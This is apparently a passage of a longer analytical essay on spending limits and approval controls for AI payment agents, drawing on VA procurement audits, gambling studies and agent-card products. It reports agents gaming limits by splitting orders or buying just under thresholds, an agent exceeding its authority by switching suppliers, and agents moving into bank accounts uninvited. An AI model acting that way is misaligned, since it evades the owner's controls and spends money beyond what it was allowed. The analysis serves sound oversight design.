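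Nobody knows exactly how common split purchases are. The VA's auditors flagged some 226,000 possible cases in 2019, according to FEDweek. These were worth over $560 million, about 11% of the roughly $5 billion the department spent on cards that year. But the auditors found them by matching details such as the date, seller and card number, so some may be legitimate. A hospital may have a good reason to order from the same supplier twice in a day.

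People can split purchases without bad intentions. *Alleged Split Purchases at the VA St. Louis Health Care System* (VA Office of Inspector General, 2018) describes the most detailed case. Staff there made 268 purchases from one building contractor in two years, and 178 of them were parts of split orders. One employee made six separate purchases, totalling almost $15,000, for fire-safety work in six rooms of the same building. The staff and the officials who approved their spending had all completed the required training, but they thought separate purchases were fine as long as each was for a different room or building. The accounting department had told them so at a training session in 2010 or 2011.

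They also thought the limit was $2,500, but for construction it was $2,000. Of the 268 purchases, 211 were above the correct limit and went through anyway. The split purchases totalled about $425,000, but the hospital got its fire-safety work, so it lost only whatever a competitive contract would have saved.

Human approval often failed to catch such purchases. At another group of VA hospitals, employees made 18 split purchases of restroom supplies, worth about $73,000, after a contract expired. VA OIG (2017) found that officials approved the same routine orders year after year without questioning them.

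Approvers also did little to check prices. VA OIG's *Audit of Pharmaceutical Purchases Made Outside the Prime Vendor Contract* (2026) examined $276.7 million of drug purchases that staff made by card instead of through the department's main supply contract. For about 93% of open-market purchases, staff had no evidence that they had compared prices or done other market research. Approving officials generally gave the purchases only a cursory look. Without that evidence, nobody could have noticed if the VA overpaid, though the missing paperwork doesn't prove that it did.

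More checking isn't always worth the trouble. The US Government Accountability Office examined a random sample of 300 small federal purchases from over 17 million for *Government Purchase Cards* (2017). About 22% lacked complete approval records, but the auditors found little sign of fraud or improper spending. They recommended that the Department of the Interior start requiring records of approval before purchases. The department refused because it expected the work to cost more than it would save.

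### What carries over to agents

A misreading like the one in St. Louis, which affected 12 cardholders, could spread much further among agents. If a model concludes that a limit applies separately to each item in an order, every copy may split orders in the same way. The agent that bought a chair as a seat and a set of legs is a small example, and it needed no dishonest motive either. But software can spot a repeat order after 22 minutes far more reliably than a busy official can, and both halves of a split order count towards a budget.

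Agents could also bunch purchases just below a limit if developers train them to finish tasks without bothering the user. An agent that must ask about anything over $50 might choose $49 headphones over a better pair at $55 that the user would have approved. Carril's results suggest that this hidden loss can be substantial, since officials abandoned thousands of purchases a year over paperwork.

A strict procedure costs a federal office and its supplier thousands of dollars, but software can check an agent's payment for a fraction of a cent. Even if the check costs one cent, and 18% of purchases are bad, it pays for itself once a bad purchase wastes more than six cents. Carril's case for giving buyers more freedom is therefore weak against automatic checks on agents, but it still has some force against requiring a person's approval, because a person's time is expensive.

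Czech and Hungarian officials could get round their thresholds partly because they estimated the contract's value themselves. An agent can't get round a spending limit this way on an ordinary purchase, because the wallet checks the actual payment. It could with a metered service or a subscription, if the user's approval depends on the agent's estimate of the final cost.

The gambling studies transfer less well, because the person who wants to keep playing also sets the limit. A shopping agent has no such craving, and a well-designed wallet doesn't let it raise its own budget or open an account elsewhere. The user can do both, though, and has a reason to when the limit blocks something they want. *One size does not fit all* argues that a single gambling limit for everyone may be too loose for people on low incomes and too tight for people on high ones. This also applies to agent budgets, so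 a wallet company that gives every user the same default should expect many of them to change it.

People can also quit. About a quarter of the customers in the Paf trial never gambled there again after their first day, whether because they had lost money or lost interest. An agent that loses $3 on headphones will accept the same swaps next month unless its software gives it a record of what happened, or someone retrains or replaces it. Norsk Tipping could phone the person whose behaviour it wanted to change, whereas a wallet company that notices an agent losing money can phone only the user, who may lower the budget or switch agents but can't retrain the model.

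## Records of agents paying in practice

By late 2026, companies were giving agents their own payment cards. PYMNTS's *FinTechs Hand AI Agents the Company Card* (2026) lists Ramp, Mercury, Corpay and Sunrate, whose cards let agents pay suppliers, book travel and buy supplies. Providers describe the limits on these cards in some detail, but they seem to have published much less about what agents buy and hardly anything about what agents waste.

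### Limits in shops, cards and wallets

Walmart announced Agent Profiles on 21 October in *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026). Each shopping agent gets its own profile inside a customer's account, and the customer can approve every purchase or let the agent buy up to a limit. Walmart gives $50, $100 and $200 as examples, but *Walmart lets AI agents buy within customer-set limits* (Rijo, 2026) points out that Walmart doesn't say whether the limit applies per order, per day or per month. An agent with a $100 limit that placed three orders a day could spend $9,000 in thirty days if the limit applied per order, $3,000 if it applied per day and $100 if it applied per month.

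The separate profiles may matter more than the limit. Until now, agents have signed in with the customer's own credentials, so the order history mixes their purchases with the customer's. With profiles, a household that uses two agents can see what each one bought, which makes it easier to drop the one that wastes money.

Walmart planned to launch the profiles by late November, so any usage data would still be thin. The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026) cites Sensor Tower figures that put Meta's Muse, one of the agents that could use the profiles, at more than 10 million downloads already. The download count doesn't measure how many people let Muse buy anything.

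Mercury provides accounts and cards to businesses. According to its *Agent cards*, a person creates each agent card in the app and sets a daily, weekly or monthly spending limit. The agent can read the card number and pay without asking anyone, but it can't raise the limit, create another agent card or unfreeze a card. It can create ordinary virtual cards, but it can't spend with them because it can't read their numbers.

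Mercury presents these limits as a cap on the customer's exposure. The cap applies to each card in each period, so two cards with $100 daily limits could still cost a company $6,000 over thirty days. The same limits apply to a thief who gets the card number from the agent's software, which Mercury doesn't control.

Companies can also restrict the merchants and categories an agent may buy from, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* (2026). More than 300,000 entrepreneurs use Mercury, though not necessarily its agent cards. Mercury's chief executive, Immad Akhund, said customers had already been giving ordinary virtual cards to agents, so some businesses evidently trusted agents with money before these protections existed.

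Some card services prevent the agent from changing its spending limit, but Anthropic's *Privacy.com* describes a connector that lets Claude create and unpause a user's virtual cards and change their limits. Unless the user has to approve those actions, the limit is only as reliable as the agent. *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks* (Cross, 2026) reports that FIS, a payment processor, has argued for agent cards with spending limits, merchant allowlists and automatic expiry. An expiry date would stop a renewing budget from adding up indefinitely.

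Card networks are also preparing for much smaller payments. In June, Mastercard (2026) introduced Agent Pay for Machines, a service for automated payments as small as a fraction of a cent. Each organisation sets its own spending limits, and software enforces them. In Mastercard's example, someone opening a flower shop asks an agent to build a website within a budget, and the agent buys the domain name, hosting and images by itself.

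At half a cent per payment, a $10 limit would allow 2,000 payments. A money pump that ran once a second would take about 33 minutes to use up the limit, and each payment would look too small to check. Mastercard named more than 30 supporting companies but did not report the number of payments. A manager at one of them, the payment company Adyen, said in the same announcement that machine-to-machine payments were "still in their early stages".

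FF News reported that the crypto company MoonPay has announced a virtual Mastercard that lets agents spend stablecoins from a blockchain wallet. MoonPay converts the coins into ordinary money at the moment of purchase, so the agent can pay any online shop that accepts Mastercard. The most the agent can lose is the wallet balance, or less if the owner sets a spending limit below it. An owner can therefore set a simple budget by keeping only $100 in the wallet, provided they don't top it up automatically.

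One of the few published figures for agents' actual spending comes from Virtuals, a platform where agents hire each other. Mao and colleagues cite an estimate of over $3 million in transactions there without a third party holding the money in escrow until the work was done. The figure is unaudited, and it measures what the agents spent rather than what they lost.

### Banks that keep outside agents out

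In one week in October, JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab said that outside agents can't move customers' money, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Authorised services can still read balances. As long as the block works, an outside agent can't lose money by moving it out of these accounts.

Blocking agents doesn't always work. Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* relays an Axios report that banks had found agents inside customers' accounts, some of them attempting transactions. Banks struggle to tell these agents from people. Schwab blocks Muse dozens of times a week, but that counts only the attempts Schwab detects.

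Albu (2026) reports in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* that Bank of America wants to settle who is liable before it allows payments by AI agents, and thinks a person should approve money leaving an account. JPMorgan said it was worried about thousands of "rogue agents". Both concerns are reasonable, but the banks also have a commercial motive to restrict agents. Agents could move idle cash out of checking accounts, which pay 0.1% on average, into accounts that pay between 3.3% and 5%. Albu cites an estimate that paying 3% on their interest-free deposits would cost JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo $47 billion a year, close to half their combined earnings.

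A customer with $5,000 in an average checking account would gain between $160 and $245 a year from such a move. The block saves that customer money only if the agent would have lost more than that through mistakes or fraud. Bank statements don't list the interest a customer missed, and there is no evidence of how well a blocked agent would have handled payments.

Amazon has taken a similar approach to shopping. According to The Straits Times, it blocked Muse in September and has moved to restrict agents from Google and OpenAI, while promoting its own Buy for Me feature.

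### Losses with a known amount

Few public accounts of an agent losing money give both the amount and the cause. In the largest loss mentioned so far, an agent trying to tip someone $100 in cryptocurrency sent tokens worth $450,000. No limit stopped the payment, but even a $10,000 limit would have if it had covered that token. Circle's global limit, for example, counts only two stablecoins. The loss came from an error in one payment, not from a cycle of trades. The owner might not have been able to sell the tokens for $450,000, because selling so many at once could have pushed the price down.

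The largest computing overrun in the *Token Budgets* catalogue was about $2,150, and whatever budget the user had in mind didn't prevent it. The catalogue's frequent retry loops again suggest faulty software more than inconsistent preferences.

Limits can't prevent some other losses. The agent that ran Anthropic's office shop gave up an $85 profit on soft drinks, probably through poor judgement. In Anthropic's trading experiment, the employees' $100 budgets didn't stop the weaker model from bargaining badly, and Anthropic noticed the difference because it compared the two models.

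Fraud is harder to count. Mao and colleagues collected evidence on twelve kinds of attack that spread from one part of an agent's system to another, such as from its reasoning to its wallet. Their category of direct evidence combines confirmed incidents with laboratory demonstrations, so it can't show how often these attacks succeed against deployed agents or how much they cost. They describe three of the twelve as more speculative.

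None of the losses with a known amount appears to have come from exploitable preferences. This is only weak evidence that money pumps are rare, because a $450,000 mistake attracts more attention than a $2 fee. Payment records would also seldom reveal a money pump. They might show three headphone purchases from one shop, but an investigator would also need to know what the agent already had and which offers it turned down.

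An agent can also break its instructions without losing money. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) gives the example of a company that approves a renewal with a named supplier. If the agent accepts a cheaper quote from a different seller, it stays within the card's limit but exceeds its authority. The company's accounts would show a saving, though the company could still lose money later if the new supplier failed to deliver.

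### How often do people refuse?

An approval rule reduces losses only if people sometimes say no. Many shoppers want that choice. Sataua (2026) reports in *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* that consumers hesitate to let agents spend their money. Anthropic's agent Claude Duet, released as a preview in October, makes online purchases with the user's approval. In a survey cited by PYMNTS, 57% of chief financial officers said their companies required two approvals or a confirmation call for outgoing payments.

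These findings show that people like approval rules and that companies use them, but they don't measure how often anyone refuses a request. No company that sells agent payment products appears to have published a refusal rate or reported whether refusals become rarer as requests accumulate. The closest evidence includes the lenient AI manager of Anthropic's shop and the officials at US veterans' hospitals who approved routine orders without questioning them, but neither case involves people approving an agent's purchases.

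Even if an approval rate were published, readers would learn little from it alone about how well users catch bad requests. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests and five of them are bad. A careful user who refuses exactly those five and a careless user who refuses five at random both have an approval rate of 95%, but the careless user catches an average of only 0.25 bad requests.

An approval rule could let through far more wasteful spending when the user has many requests to review. Suppose a user gets 40 purchase requests a month, two of which would waste $30 each, and catches nine out of ten bad requests. On average, $6 a month is wasted. If the user gets 400 requests with the same share of bad ones and catches only one in five, $480 is wasted. These catch rates are invented, but they show why a company shouldn't assume that an approval rule tested on a few purchases will work on hundreds.

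A second approver helps if the two people check independently. If each misses 20% of bad payments, only 4% get past both. But if the second person trusts the first and signs without looking, 20% still get through. Requiring a second approver doesn't work if the agent can approve its own requests. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns about agents that can create a supplier, approve its invoice and release the payment, steps that companies normally give to different people.

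A payment company could measure how well approval works by occasionally sending users an obviously bad request and blocking the payment if they approve it. The share of these requests that users refuse would be much more informative than the overall approval rate, especially if the company compared people who get five requests a month with people who get fifty.

### What a limit hides

Suppose an agent with a $90 budget spends all of it on worthless goods. Without the budget, it might have lost $91 or $5,000. The account statement would look the same in either case, so nobody can say how much money the limit saved.

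Declined payments are partial evidence of how much loss spending limits prevent. Mercury automatically declines transactions that break a company's rules, so it could count how often agents attempt them and for how much. But a declined payment might have been a good purchase, and an agent that knows its limit may never attempt a larger payment, leaving no decline to count.

Losses below the spending limit are even harder to find. Mercury's customers can dispute an agent's purchases like any other card payment, but they will dispute only the ones they notice and think are worth the trouble. Companies that sell payment products also have good reason to publish a list of partners but little reason to publish how much their customers' agents waste.

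A card issuer could learn more by randomly giving new agent cards a default limit of $100 or $200. It could then ask owners which purchases they regretted and compare the totals between the two groups. Some owners would change the default, but the issuer could still compare everyone by their starting limit.

### Do losses reach the developers?

No developer appears to have said publicly that it trains its agents on losses from real purchases, and no company appears to have published figures on customers who switch agents after losing money. Such training or switching would be the clearest evidence of selection pressure.

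Anthropic's office shop is the closest example of an agent being changed because it lost money. Anthropic changed the shop's models, tools and procedures after the losses, but the shop was an experiment, and Anthropic would have released the newer models anyway. Most of the changes improved the agent's surroundings, and nothing suggests that they made its preferences more consistent.

In July, Ramp launched a tool that shows companies their spending on AI subscriptions and model use, according to PYMNTS. A company could use it to choose a cheaper model, which would put some pressure on developers to reduce computing costs, but the tool wouldn't show which model makes worse purchases.

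Walmart will block agents that break its terms, but an agent can overpay for headphones without breaking them, and Walmart earns money from the sale. The banks and Amazon turn away even careful outside agents while building their own tools, so they select agents by who owns them rather than by how little they lose. JPMorgan, for example, is developing a service that moves customers' idle cash.

The information needed to choose between agents based on their losses is split among different parties. A card issuer knows the amount and the merchant, a developer may have a record of the agent's reasoning, and often only the customer knows whether the purchase was worth the money. PYMNTS reports that Bank of America is writing liability rules with agent developers, which could give those developers a reason to start collecting this information.
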